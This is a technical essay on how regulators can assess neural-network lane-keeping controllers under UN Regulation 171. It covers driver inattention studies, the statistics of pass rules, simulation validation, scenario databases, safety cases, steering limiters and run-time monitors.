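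In a 2024 study, IIHS followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. As the drivers learned how the attention reminders worked, they responded quickly enough that fewer reminders escalated to stronger warnings. But they also looked away and let go of the wheel more often around the time of a reminder, and let go again sooner after it stopped. They had learned how much inattention the system allowed. A manufacturer that counted only escalated warnings would have concluded that these drivers were becoming more attentive.

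IIHS has also surveyed regular users of hands-free systems. ETSC reports that 53 percent of the users of one system and 42 percent of the users of another were comfortable treating their system as self-driving. Their survey answers may differ from their behavior on the road, but experienced users might be expected to know their system's limits best.

The largest body of evidence from crashes comes from NHTSA, which closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024 after reviewing 956 reported crashes. It sorted 467 of them into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. NHTSA found that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and at least ten seconds in 19 of those. In another 111 crashes, the car left the road after the driver had switched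 off the steering assistance by mistake, and in the remaining 145 it left a slippery road.

These figures count only crashes, so they do not measure how often drivers caught an error. A hazard that is obvious to an investigator may also have been hard for the driver to recognise at the time. But five seconds is several times longer than even a slow reaction in the experiments above, so slow reflexes can't have been the main problem in these 59 crashes.

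Regulation 171 might have prevented some of the crashes. Many of the cars relied on detecting force on the steering wheel, whereas under the European rules a driver who looked away for ten seconds would have received two requests to look up. Those requests would not have helped a driver who was watching the road and waiting for the car to brake, as in Victor's experiment.

### Fewer failures and weaker supervision

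All of this bears on what happens as learned controllers improve. A simple model separates the controller's contribution from the driver's:

harm rate = failure rate × share not caught

Here a failure is an error that would cause harm if nobody intervened. The table starts with the earlier example of one failure every 1,000 hours, then shows the figures for better controllers. All the figures are invented for illustration.

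| Controller and driver | Hours between dangerous errors | Share not caught | Uncorrected errors per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Controller ten times better, driver unchanged | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Controller ten times better, driver less attentive | 10,000 | 1% | 1 |
| Controller ten times better, driver much less attentive | 10,000 | 5% | 5 |
| Controller a thousand times better, nobody watching | 1,000,000 | 100% | 1 |

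If the controller becomes ten times more reliable but drivers miss ten times the share of its errors, harm stays the same, and if they miss fifty times the share, harm rises fivefold. Once errors are as rare as one in a million hours, harm is no higher than at the starting point even with nobody watching. The risk is in the long range between the first and last rows, where the controller is reliable enough that people stop checking it but still makes errors often enough to require checking.

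The driver's lack of practice adds to the problem. Someone who uses the system for 300 hours a year would meet an error about once every three years before the tenfold improvement, and about once every 33 years after it. Most drivers would then have no practice at correcting errors when they first faced a dangerous one.

The most important unknown is how quickly attention declines as failures become rarer. ETSC calls this decline the "automation paradox", and *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, an evidence review published by the British government, found that drivers pay less attention with level 2 systems than when driving manually. Both support the direction of the effect. The experiments described above varied the severity of the error, the driver's other tasks or how the car monitored the driver, but none varied how often the controller failed, so the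 1 percent and 5 percent in the table could both be far from the truth.

It would also be hard to show that drivers catch 99.9 percent of errors. Researchers would need about 3,000 trials without a miss to be 95 percent confident, and each trial would need a driver who was not expecting a failure. fka had 151 lane drifts, and some drivers experienced more than one.

The share not caught has two parts, because some errors are too fast for anyone. If *q* is the share that even an attentive driver could not correct, and *m* is the share of the remaining errors that drivers miss through inattention, then:

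share not caught = q + (1 − q)m

If *q* is 2 percent and *m* is 5 percent, the result is 6.9 percent. Perfect monitoring would reduce this only to 2 percent. A tighter steering limit that cut *q* to 0.5 percent, with no change in attention, would reduce it to about 5.5 percent. Neither measure can replace the other, so an assessor needs separate evidence for each.

### Better monitoring and better drivers

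Defenders of supervised driving can reply, with some justification, that much of this evidence comes from cars with poor monitoring. In fka's experiments, drivers mostly responded quickly when the car asked them to look up, and hands-off drivers with camera monitoring watched the road at least as much as hands-on drivers without it. IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 systems in March 2024, and ETSC reports that IIHS found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

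Stricter monitoring would reduce the time drivers spend looking away, but it might not reduce the lapses of thought that cameras can't measure. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an article that supports camera monitoring, says complacency is inevitable with more advanced systems and argues that monitoring alone will eventually not be enough. Discussing lane changes that the car starts by itself, an IIHS scientist told ETSC that "no one knows what safeguards are 'enough'" to keep drivers sufficiently involved.

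Keeping the hands on the wheel may help even when the driver is not paying attention. In interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a user of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta said that if the system jerks the wheel while the driver is holding it, the driver's grip automatically disengages the system. The grip resists a sudden turn before the driver has decided to act, which could matter when the car is a second from the lane marking. It would help less against a slow drift and would not help if the system failed to brake.

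Training is the other common proposal. The British government's review recommends it, and ETSC's *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* points out that driver education does not currently prepare people to monitor an assisted driving system. Experience seems to help with some tasks. Paula and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who knew a system's limits and had already used it braked about as quickly as manual drivers.

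Written information appears to help drivers much less. In a second test, Paula and colleagues made the car brake hard for no reason, with a lorry behind. The driver could override the braking only by pressing the accelerator, and 25 of the 32 participants failed to do so. Half of the participants had read an information sheet, based on real owners' manuals, that explained how to override the braking. At least nine of those 16 must therefore have failed. The information that drivers must confirm they have read under Regulation 171 may help no more than this sheet did.

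Practice in a simulator or on a track would probably work better, though drivers could only rehearse failures that the course's designers had thought of. Drivers can learn to expect trouble at roadworks, and fka found that experienced users put their hands on the wheel earlier when they could foresee that the system was about to reach a limit. But they cannot foresee that a network will swerve because of an unusual pattern of shadows.

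## What do the approval tests show about a learned controller?

Drivers can't reliably correct a fast steering error, so an approval authority would like to know how often a controller makes one. The physical tests in Regulation 171 show only whether the car can do what its manufacturer declared, in a small number of runs. They are a reasonable way to catch a poor system or an exaggerated claim, but they reveal little about how often a good system fails. With a learned controller, a successful run is also weaker evidence of how the car would perform in similar, untested conditions.

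### Base tests, extended tests and a road drive

Annex 4 sets out the tests, all of which the authority or its technical service must perform or witness. The details here come from the original version. The 02 series changes some of these details, and according to GlobalAutoRegs, late amendments to that series deleted several diagrams and test conditions.

A base test checks a limit the manufacturer has declared, such as the highest speed at which the car can avoid a stationary vehicle. An extended test varies the conditions to see whether the car still behaves the same way. The authority must also drive the car in traffic, or watch someone else drive it, in at least one country where the system will operate.

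UNECE derives the pass criteria solely from the regulation's requirements and the manufacturer's declarations. If one company declares that its car can avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 60 km/h and another declares 110 km/h, each car has to meet only its own figure. Whatever the manufacturer declares, the car's emergency braking must still work as well as other UN regulations require. Beyond that minimum, passing a base test mainly shows that the manufacturer described its system accurately.

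Several base tests resemble situations that have caused trouble for supervising drivers. In one, a lead car travelling at 50 km/h pulls out of the lane three seconds, or about 42 metres, before it would reach a stationary vehicle. Victor and colleagues used a similar event in their track experiment. The approval test measures only the car's response, not whether a driver would have stepped in.

Track tests usually use soft dummies in place of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Each dummy must have the characteristics by which the system's sensors would identify the real thing. Engineers can measure how strongly a dummy reflects radar, but they often don't know which characteristics a neural network uses, as the roadworks experiments with cones and signs showed. This makes it harder to specify a suitable dummy for a neural network.

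The track can cause a similar problem, because a system that works only on motorways may not switch on there. The manufacturer may therefore modify the system for the test, but has to document the change and show that it doesn't affect the results. This is easy if the road type comes from a map and a single line of code checks it. It would be much harder if the network inferred the road type from the same images it uses to steer.

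### The lane-keeping test on a curved track

Suppose a manufacturer declares that its car can follow a lane at up to 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration. The authority chooses a curved track with a marking on each side, and a speed within the declared range. One example is the standard bend described in Annex 4, which has a radius of 374 metres.

In the first part of the base test, the lateral acceleration needed to follow the bend must be between 80 and 90 percent of the declared maximum, or 2.4 to 2.7 m/s². On the example bend, the car must therefore hold a constant speed between about 108 and 114 km/h. The test driver applies no force to the wheel, for instance by letting go of it. The run succeeds if the car meets the lane-keeping requirements, including the rule against unintentionally crossing a lane marking.

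In the second part, the authority picks a speed and radius that require a lateral acceleration at least 0.3 m/s² above the declared maximum. On the same bend, that means driving faster than about 126 km/h, and the car may be unable to stay in its lane. Annex 4 has no separate criterion for this part, so the authority would presumably check that the car warns the driver and keeps assisting, as the regulation requires at its boundary conditions.

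The manufacturer may have declared several speed ranges with different maximum accelerations, in which case the authority repeats both parts for each range.

The base test can be very short. The example bend is 70 metres long, including the stretches where the curve tightens and eases, and the car drives through it in just over two seconds. Two successful runs of each part would therefore involve less than nine seconds of cornering. An authority can choose a longer bend, and the extended test must last long enough for the assessor to judge how the car holds its position.

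In the extended test, the authority must vary the speed, the curvature and the type of lane boundary. At least one run must exceed the declared maximum acceleration, and one must include an S-bend, which is about 170 metres long in the standard layout. If the system can steer by a road edge or a single marking, the authority also tests this ability.

Annex 4 lets the authority group variations into a single test design. Three speeds, three curvatures and three boundary types make 27 combinations, but three runs can include each speed, curvature and boundary type once. This is reasonable for a conventional lane keeper, because the effects of speed and curvature on its steering can usually be predicted separately. A learned controller might pass all three runs and still fail at one of the 24 untested combinations.

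The authority is also supposed to check that the system does not "unreasonably switch its control strategy" when conditions depart from those of the base test. This requirement would catch a car with a special program for the test track. A learned controller may have no identifiable strategy to switch, so the assessor can only compare how the car moves. The standard S-bend's dimensions are public, and a developer could include many recordings of it in the training data without intending to cheat. The network would then drive that bend better than an ordinary one. An authority can reduce this risk by choosing curves, markings and times of day that the manufacturer doesn't know in advance.

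### Driving on public roads

The authority chooses the route, the time of day and the conditions for the road drive. The drive must include difficult situations, such as tight curves, changing speed limits and erratic vehicles ahead, and bring the car close to its declared boundaries. UNECE recommends holding the drive after the car has passed all the track tests and the document audit.

Annex 4 sets no minimum distance or duration for the drive. It has to be long enough for the assessor to observe the system against all the relevant requirements, except those for failures and safety-critical situations. If the route doesn't include a situation within the declared boundaries, the manufacturer can supply evidence from its own testing instead.

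A road drive is probably the best way to see a learned controller do something unexpected, because real roads contain combinations of conditions that nobody would think to build on a track. But if the controller makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 hours, a ten-hour drive has only about a 1 percent chance of including one. A drive in one country is also little evidence of how the controller will behave on roads elsewhere, even though other countries will recognise the approval.

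How much the assessor can learn depends partly on which data the authority records. Under Annex 4, the authority may record any data channel that the system uses or generates, but it doesn't have to. It could log the network's planned path and find moments when the path briefly crossed a lane marking before the network corrected itself. Such near misses would be far more common than actual lane departures.

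France proposed a related improvement in May 2026, in a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Whenever a UN regulation requires an authority to verify the timing of an intervention, the manufacturer would have to explain how to identify when the system starts to intervene. If the only sign is a symbol on a screen, the manufacturer would also have to state how far the symbol lags behind the system. A lag of 0.3 seconds matters far more in a lane departure that takes one second than in a test of an 18-second warning sequence.

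### Tests left to agreement, and China's approach

Under Annex 4, the manufacturer and the authority agree on the test scenarios and procedures for several subjects, including lane changes, responses to failures and the automatic stop for an unresponsive driver. This follows from the regulation's technology-neutral style.

China seems to want more detail. In January 2026 it was still working on its own counterpart to Regulation 171, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Its plans for parking show more about how it approaches testing. In May, according to GlobalAutoRegs, two Chinese standards organisations, CATARC and NTCAS, complained to GRVA that the UN rules do not specify how parking functions should perform or how to test them. China is writing separate national standards for assisted and automated parking, and expected to approve the assisted parking standard by the end of 2026 and the automated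 one early in 2027.

If China takes the same view of lane keeping, its standard will probably contain more prescribed tests than Annex 4. This would make results easier to compare between manufacturers and give a lenient authority less discretion. But a fixed list of tests is easier to train for, which is a particular drawback with learned controllers.

### Two successes out of three

The authority runs each base test twice. The car meets the required performance if it succeeds both times. If it fails one of the two runs, the authority repeats the test once, and the car must succeed in that run.

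Let *p* be the probability that the car succeeds in any one run, and assume that the runs are independent. It can succeed twice in a row, with probability p². It can also have one success and one failure, in either order, and then succeed in the third run, with probability 2p(1 − p) × p. Adding these gives the chance of passing:

P = p² + 2p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p)

A car that succeeds 90 percent of the time has about a 97 percent chance of passing, and one that succeeds only half the time still has a 50 percent chance.

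The car also can't pass the base test unless the manufacturer supplies documents showing that the car meets the separate 90 percent standard for declared capabilities. Nominally, 90 percent is much stricter than two successes in three.

How much the tests show depends on how many the manufacturer ran, and Appendix 4 to Annex 3 sets no minimum. Nine successes in ten runs would satisfy the wording. A car with a true success rate of 70 percent would do at least that well about 15 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 80 percent would do so about 38 percent of the time. A manufacturer that ran several series of ten and reported the best would be more likely to reach nine out of ten.

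How many runs would be enough? Suppose the car succeeds in all *n* runs. If its true success rate were only 90 percent, the chance of this happening would be 0.9ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is higher, the authority needs this chance to be below 5 percent:

0.9ⁿ < 0.05, so n = 29

Two successful runs show with 95 percent confidence only that a learned controller's true success rate is above about 22 percent. To show a success rate of 99 percent with the same confidence, the controller would need 299 runs without a failure.

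The table compares the regulation's pass rule with a stricter one that requires 29 runs without a failure.

| True success rate | Passes two out of three | Passes 29 out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Almost never |
| 80% | 90% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 97% | 5% |
| 99% | 99.97% | 75% |
| 99.9% | Almost always | 97% |

The stricter rule would reject a car with a 99 percent success rate a quarter of the time, but the testing time would be manageable. If each run took ten minutes to set up and complete, 29 runs would take about five hours and 299 would take about 50. An authority may already require additional runs to confirm a manufacturer's declaration, so it could ask for 29 without changing the regulation.

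A car must pass many base tests, and a poor system is unlikely to pass them all. With three speed ranges, there would be six lane-keeping tests. A car that succeeded on half its runs would pass all six less than 2 percent of the time, while one that succeeded on 90 percent of its runs would pass all six 84 percent of the time. The tests also take place near the limit of what the system can do, and most bends on real roads are gentler. But even the whole set can hardly distinguish a car that fails once in 100 runs from one that fails once in 10,000, a difference that would be enormous on the road.

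The retry is also hard to reconcile with the lane-marking rule. If a car crosses a marking in the first run and then succeeds twice, it has met the base test's pass rule but broken the lane-marking rule. With a learned controller, the authority would have good reason to investigate before accepting the retry.

### Runs that only look identical

A conventional lane keeper's detector reduces each image to a distance and an angle, so small differences between runs mostly disappear before they can affect the steering. If the car passes a test once and then fails it, the most likely explanations are a mistake in the test, such as a wrong speed, or a fault in the car. A third run helps the authority decide which result to believe.

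A neural network never receives exactly the same input on two track runs. The sun moves, the tyres warm up and the car enters the bend a few centimetres further left. At 110 km/h, a camera that takes 36 pictures a second photographs the road about every 85 centimetres, so even two perfectly driven runs would produce pictures from slightly different places. These differences usually don't affect the steering, but small changes in a network's input can sometimes change its output considerably. A failure in one run may therefore reveal a weakness that the other two runs did not expose.

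The variation between runs comes mostly from the inputs, which nobody can reproduce exactly outdoors. UNECE defines a deterministic system as one in which the same inputs always produce the same output, and a network with fixed weights can come close to this. An authority could check whether a network does so by recording the camera images from a failed run and feeding them to the network again. If the same planned path appears each time, the failure is repeatable, and engineers can alter the images to look for its cause.

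The calculation of 29 runs assumes that the runs are independent, but runs made on one afternoon share the same light, paint and road surface. Suppose a network fails whenever the sun is low and at no other time, and the sun is low for 10 percent of the time the system is in use. Its true success rate is 90 percent, but it would succeed in every run made around midday, whether there were 29 or 290. Spreading the runs over several days, tracks and times of day would provide better evidence than just making more of them.

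A failure that lies between two tested conditions can also be hard to find. If the network fails only when the sun's height is within a particular three-degree band, an authority that tests at heights 15 degrees apart has a one in five chance of hitting the band. Testing every three degrees would find it, but would take 20 tests to cover the range from the horizon to 60 degrees. If the failure also depended on the road's curvature and the wear on the paint, and each also had to be tested at 20 values, the authority would need 8,000 tests.

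Assessors have reason to expect conventional systems to behave smoothly between the tested points. A manufacturer could try to give them a reason to expect the same of a learned controller, for example by showing across several hundred closely spaced tests that the car's position in the lane changes only gradually as light and curvature change. This would make a narrow band of failures less plausible but would not rule one out.

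### The 2026 amendment on repeatability

Two draft supplements to the regulation, one to the original version and one to the 01 series, deal with part of this problem in Annex 4. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes the subject of the 01 series draft as "non-rule-based algorithm repeatability". The draft for the original version, which GRVA revised on 22 May, adds paragraph 4.2.2.2 on "non-repeatable outcomes" (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

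The new paragraph comes directly after the one that requires testers to keep the driver's settings and inputs from affecting the result. This placement suggests that it was added because a learned controller introduces another source of variation, which testers can't control. The French expert had raised the same difficulty during GRVA's earlier discussions of AI.

A provision on non-repeatable outcomes would help if authorities treated mixed results as a sign that the success rate is below 100 percent and asked for enough runs to estimate it. But accepting "the algorithm is not rule-based" as an explanation for a failed run would do harm, because a driver whose car leaves its lane is in danger even if the car might have stayed there on another attempt.

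GRVA adopted both supplements with amendments in May 2026 and sent them for a vote in November. Countries then have a period in which to object, so text approved in that vote would be unlikely to take effect before mid-2027. The supplement to the original version also adds a definition of "evidence", clarifies the requirements for base and extended tests, and changes two paragraphs on simulation.

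### What simulation can add

Engineers can repeat a run exactly in a simulator, but not on a track. Annex 5, on the credibility of virtual testing, recommends that even simulations with random elements allow this. Engineers can then change one feature of the scene at a time, as Gerstenecker and colleagues did. A simulator can also run far more tests. Showing a success rate of 99.99 percent would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. At six seconds each, that is 50 hours of simulated driving, which several computers could finish overnight.

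Regulation 171 lets manufacturers use simulation to demonstrate variations of a physical test if the authority agrees. They can also use it to verify the safety concept in situations that are difficult to create on a track, but then the simulation must comply with Annex 5 and the manufacturer must show how the simulated results correlate with physical tests.

The annex describes several methods, which differ in how much of the real car they include.

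| Method | What is real | What it may miss in a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop replay | Recorded images and the driving software | Errors that build up, because steering doesn't change the next image |
| Software in the loop | The driving software | Effects of real images and of the car's own computer |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and the car's computer | Effects of real light on real cameras |
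| Vehicle in the loop | The whole car, on a track or test bed | Effects of surroundings that are partly virtual |

Recorded drives and closed-loop simulation both have drawbacks for testing a controller that steers from camera images. A recording gives the network real images, but they follow the original driver's path however the network steers. A closed-loop simulation responds to the network's steering, but its images are generated, and the network may react to artificial shadows or textures that no person would notice.

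Under Annex 5, assessors should consider what a simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, whether its users are competent, and whether it suits its purpose. The manufacturer should check the code for errors, vary the inputs to find which ones most affect the results, compare the results with physical tests, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. If the uncertainty is large, the manufacturer should add a safety margin.

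Most of this is worded as recommendations, and the manufacturer sets the required accuracy itself. It must justify why the difference between simulation and reality is acceptable, but Annex 5 sets no numerical limit. The annex also recommends that assessors not substitute their own judgement for the manufacturer's on whether its staff are experienced enough.

This procedure should work well for the movement of the car. Tyres and suspension follow known physics, so a model that is accurate at 80 and 120 km/h is probably accurate at 100. Annex 5 relies on the same reasoning when it calls for enough validation scenarios to give confidence in the scenarios left out. The reasoning is much weaker for a network's reaction to generated images. The simulated and real cars might follow almost the same path in every comparison and still react differently to the next scene.

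A simple inequality shows how much this matters. If a car fails in reality, then either it also fails in the simulation of the same run, or the simulation and reality disagree. Therefore:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of disagreement

Suppose a manufacturer completes 30,000 simulated runs without a failure, so the simulated failure rate is probably below 0.01 percent. It then repeats 29 of them on a track and gets the same result every time. Those 29 comparisons show, with 95 percent confidence, only that simulation and track disagree in fewer than 10 percent of runs. The upper bound on the real car's failure rate is therefore hardly better than 29 track runs alone would have given. If 299 comparisons all agreed, the bound would fall to about 1 percent.

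This is a worst-case calculation. Engineers usually know something about why a simulation is inaccurate, and many disagreements would not involve leaving the lane. Simulation is also excellent for finding failures, because a failure that engineers can reproduce on a track is real even if the simulator was crude, but it is much weaker evidence that failures are rare.

In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper on fully automated driving, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) call virtual testing very promising because it can cover many scenarios quickly and safely. But they describe validating the simulation models as a challenge and consider physical tests necessary to check and complement them. They report no measurements of how closely simulated and real results agree. An authority would need such measurements for the particular network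 and simulator it is assessing, because good agreement for one network would not guarantee the same for another.

### Counting scenarios

The authority has to judge whether a manufacturer's tests cover enough of the conditions in which the system will operate. Engineers increasingly assess this coverage with scenario databases. The *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0*, from the Japanese carmakers' association JAMA, describes one with three levels of abstraction and a defined range of what is reasonably foreseeable. In a typical scheme, the most abstract level describes the event in words, such as "a car cuts in ahead". The next gives ranges for speed and distance, and the last gives exact values for a single test.

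Op den Camp and de Gelder, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, point out that the number of possible scenarios is virtually infinite. A useful collection of scenarios has to represent the conditions in which the system operates, including rare ones, and they do not think any organisation can build one alone. The European project SUNRISE has therefore developed a way to search several databases at once, and its successor, SYNERGIES, is developing measures of how completely the results cover a given set of conditions.

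With good statistics on how often each scenario occurs, engineers can estimate the total risk. For each scenario *s*, they multiply its frequency E(s), the probability of a crash P(s) and the harm C(s) that a crash would cause, then add the results:

R = Σ E(s) × P(s) × C(s)

This estimate would suit Regulation 171, whose definition of unreasonable risk also concerns total risk.

The weakness is that people divide the road into scenarios using categories that make sense to people, because the descriptions in these databases do not depend on the technology of the system under test. Suppose a car passes ten roadworks per 1,000 hours of driving, one in 100 of them has no cones, and the network steers the car out of its lane at half of those. If every roadworks scenario in the database includes cones, testing will put the probability of failure at zero. On the road, the car would leave its lane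 at a site without cones about once every 20,000 hours.

A more detailed database could separate roadworks with cones from those without, but someone would first have to suspect that cones mattered. Manufacturers can search for objects that affect the car's behaviour by systematically removing or replacing them in simulated scenes, and add a new scenario whenever the behaviour changes. An approval authority would learn more about a learned controller from the results of this search than from a high coverage figure.

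## What can a safety argument rest on without a complete failure list?

Track tests, steering limits and studies of drivers each give an approval authority part of an answer, and a safety case is the usual way to combine them. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting.

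Engineers organise a failure list by cause, so one unknown cause leaves it incomplete. Most of a safety case for a learned controller can still rest on claims that don't depend on the cause of a failure, provided that they hold when several things go wrong at once. For example, if separate software limits how hard the car can steer, the limit applies whether the network misread a shadow or a traffic cone.

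### A fragment for lane keeping

A safety case consists of claims, the evidence for them, and the arguments that connect the two. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top. Assurance 2.0, a newer method by Bloomfield and Rushby, adds "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. The manufacturer must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

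For lane keeping, the top claim might be that, no more than once in 100,000 hours in the declared conditions, the car crosses a lane marking before the driver can stop it. The figure is invented, but the claim needs a figure because no sample of drives could show that such a crossing never happens. The table lists the claims that would support the top claim.

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | Needs a list of causes? | A possible defeater |
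|---|---|---|---|
| The training and test recordings represent the declared conditions | Counts by road type, weather, light and country | No, but it needs a list of conditions | No recording shows roadworks without cones |
| The network plans a path out of the lane at most once in 25,000 hours | Track, road and simulator tests | No | Most tests took place around midday |
| After such an error, the car's sideways acceleration relative to the lane stays within 0.5 m/s² | Analysis of the limiting software | Only for the limiter itself | The limiter and the network share a camera |
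| The car warns the driver about unfamiliar scenes | Measured detection and false alarm rates | No | Some dangerous scenes look familiar |
| Drivers stop at least three quarters of these errors before the marking | Experiments with unexpected errors | No, only types of error | Participants were more alert than ordinary drivers |
| The car detects faults in cameras, computers and steering, or they do no harm | Conventional failure analysis | Yes | Two faults occur together |

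Only the last claim depends entirely on a conventional failure list. The claim about the limiter requires a failure list for the limiter's own code and sensors, which engineers can write. The data claim requires someone to name the conditions, such as low sun, but not to know what the network will do in them.

If the network makes an error once in 25,000 hours and drivers stop three quarters of the errors in time, the car crosses a marking once in 100,000 hours. The crosswind experiment suggests that drivers stop roughly three quarters of errors capped at 0.5 m/s². On that estimate, the driver makes the car only four times safer than the network alone, so the safety argument has to rest mostly on the network's own performance.

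The multiplication also assumes that drivers are equally likely to catch an error wherever the network makes one. Suppose that the sun is low for 10 percent of driving time, and that drivers miss 20 percent of errors in ordinary light and 70 percent in low sun. Averaged over driving time, they miss 25 percent, as the table allows. But if the network makes 80 percent of its errors in low sun, drivers miss 60 percent of the errors that actually occur:

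0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 60%

The car then crosses a marking about once in 42,000 hours. The network's figure and the drivers' average are both correct, but the top claim is false. An authority should therefore ask for both figures broken down by condition. Chen and colleagues cite a similar argument by Pai, who thinks engineers must assess the safety of the whole system, including the people in it, and not just the learned component.

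Assurance 2.0 names the steps used here. "Concretion" turns a vague claim, such as "acceptably safe", into a specific one. "Decomposition" splits a claim into simpler ones, "calculation" combines figures, and "evidence incorporation" attaches the test reports. "Substitution" replaces a claim with one that is equivalent or more useful. For instance, the second row of the table uses a count of planned paths that leave the lane, because engineers can find these in recordings even when the driver intervened.

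Chen and colleagues apply six headings from manufacturing to an end-to-end driving system to make its safety case more complete: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. They use the headings at every stage from requirements to use on the road. One of the researchers works at Wayve, a British company that develops such systems. UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, lists topics that a safety case must address but sets no pass mark. Such checklists stop an author from forgetting a topic, but they can't identify an unknown cause of failure. For example, "environment" includes roadworks without cones, but the heading helps only an author who already suspects that cones matter.

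### Evidence about training data

Annex 3 of Regulation 171 doesn't mention training data, so a manufacturer has to find a method elsewhere. The main candidate is ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It extends the development process of ISO 26262 to hazards specific to AI, the quality and coverage of training and test data, and monitoring of the AI in use. ISO/TS 5083 treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety documents and validation. It covers level 3 and 4 systems, in which the driver is no longer the safety mechanism, so the maker of a supervised system would have to add the claim about drivers.

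AMLAS, a method from the University of York, shows how to build the argument. It starts from what the vehicle must do and derives requirements for the learned component, then for its data, and finally for testing and deployment. For lane keeping, the steps might run as follows:

1. The car must stay in its lane in all declared light conditions.
2. The planned path must therefore stay within 30 centimetres of the lane centre on ordinary stretches of road.
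3. The training data must include every light condition, and recoveries from the edge of the lane.
4. Engineers must test the network on roads that do not appear in the training data.

The last step matters because recordings of the same road on two different days can be nearly identical. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the test partly measures how well the controller has memorized that road.

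According to Chen and colleagues, the evidence AMLAS requires is complex and expensive to produce, and much of the work is manual. They also say the method concentrates on development and does not fully address systems that keep learning in use. This last limitation matters less for a network whose weights stay fixed between approved updates.

Even a very large collection of recordings can lack rare scenes. Suppose that cars meet a particular kind of roadworks once in 100,000 hours, and a manufacturer records 50,000 hours of driving chosen at random. The chance that the recordings contain no example is:

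e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

Manufacturers can collect more rare scenes by searching for them, as Tesla does with its automatic triggers. But the resulting collection no longer shows how often each scene occurs on the road. A manufacturer therefore needs two collections, one enriched with rare, difficult scenes for training and one random sample for estimating error rates. An assessor should check that the manufacturer used each collection for its intended purpose.

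Good data also doesn't guarantee good driving. Ullrich and colleagues surveyed AI safety research and found that it is still unclear how biased data, poor data quality or changes between training and use affect safety. They suggest treating the data as a set of assumptions to test. If observations contradict an assumption, the developer can change the method or narrow the conditions of use. Under Regulation 171, narrowing the conditions would mean declaring a stricter system boundary.

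Evidence about the data is most useful for interpreting other evidence. An authority that knows the test recordings came from 12 countries has a reason to expect similar results in those countries, but the origin of the recordings does not show what the results were. Assurance 2.0 calls a claim that justifies a step in the reasoning a "side claim", and the claim about data would work well as one.

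In September 2025, GRVA received a "Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems". GlobalAutoRegs lists two documents under that title. Because the title refers only to automated driving, such guidance would not oblige the maker of a supervised system to do anything. An authority could still draw questions from it, since nothing in Annex 3 prevents an assessor from asking about data.

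### A rule-based layer around the network

The claim about the steering limit is the easiest to establish. With the cap applied relative to the road, as discussed earlier, the limiter keeps the sideways acceleration that the network requests, a_net, within 0.5 m/s² of the acceleration needed to follow the road, a_road:

a_out = min(max(a_net, a_road − 0.5), a_road + 0.5)

An engineer who knows nothing about the network can prove from the formula that the limit holds for any request, and then check that the code implements the formula.

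The proof depends on a_road, the lateral acceleration needed to follow the road, being correct. At 100 km/h, a bend with a radius of 400 metres needs about 1.9 m/s². If the limiter's map gives the radius as 500 metres, the limiter calculates 1.5 m/s², and the car's acceleration can then differ from the correct value by almost 0.9 m/s². An error that large would carry the car to the lane marking in about 1.4 seconds instead of 1.8.

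Engineers can list most of the ways a conventional lane detector fails, so the detector could be a practical way to set the system's boundaries. The manufacturer could declare that the learned controller assists only where the conventional detector detects the lane clearly. The car could measure that condition, and an authority could verify it.

The drawback is that the car would have to stop assisting on unmarked roads and at confusing roadworks, where a learned controller may have the greatest advantage over older systems. A manufacturer would resist this. As a compromise, it could propose that the car continue at a lower speed when the detector loses the lane, with a cap on total steering instead of the cap relative to the road.

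Rules can also limit speed. Let d be the distance that an independent sensor has confirmed to be clear, t the system's reaction time and b its braking rate. The car can stop within the clear distance if:

v × t + v² / (2b) ≤ d

With 100 metres clear, a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², the highest permitted speed is about 105 km/h. This rule would help with a network that detects an obstacle but plans to drive through it, as TransFuser++ did in the simulator. However, it works only if the sensor detects the obstacle, and frequent false detections would make the car brake unnecessarily.

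A limiter can also block a correct manoeuvre. If a load falls from a lorry, the car may need to move a metre sideways to miss it. At a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², this takes about 0.8 seconds, or 23 metres of travel at 100 km/h. At 0.5 m/s², it takes 2 seconds, or 56 metres. These figures ignore the time needed to build up the acceleration. The safety case must therefore also claim that the limiter prevents more harm than it causes. A manufacturer could test this by replaying recorded emergencies with and without the limiter. The car could still brake in either case.

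### Monitors for unfamiliar scenes

A limiter reduces the effect of an error, while a run-time monitor is meant to detect when an error is likely. Ullrich and colleagues describe one monitoring approach, out-of-distribution detection, which compares current sensor input with the training data. Another approach runs several separately trained networks and treats disagreement between them as a sign of low confidence. Ullrich and colleagues note that researchers have not yet clarified how such duplicate networks affect safety.

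Three figures decide how much a monitor helps the driver. Call the share of errors it detects D, the share of those detected early enough to act on W, and the share of timely warnings that drivers respond to correctly H. The monitor prevents this share of the errors that drivers would otherwise miss:

D × W × H

If D is 90 percent, W is 50 percent and H is 80 percent, the monitor prevents 36 percent (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8). A manufacturer that quoted only the detection rate, D, would make the monitor seem 2.5 times as effective as it is.

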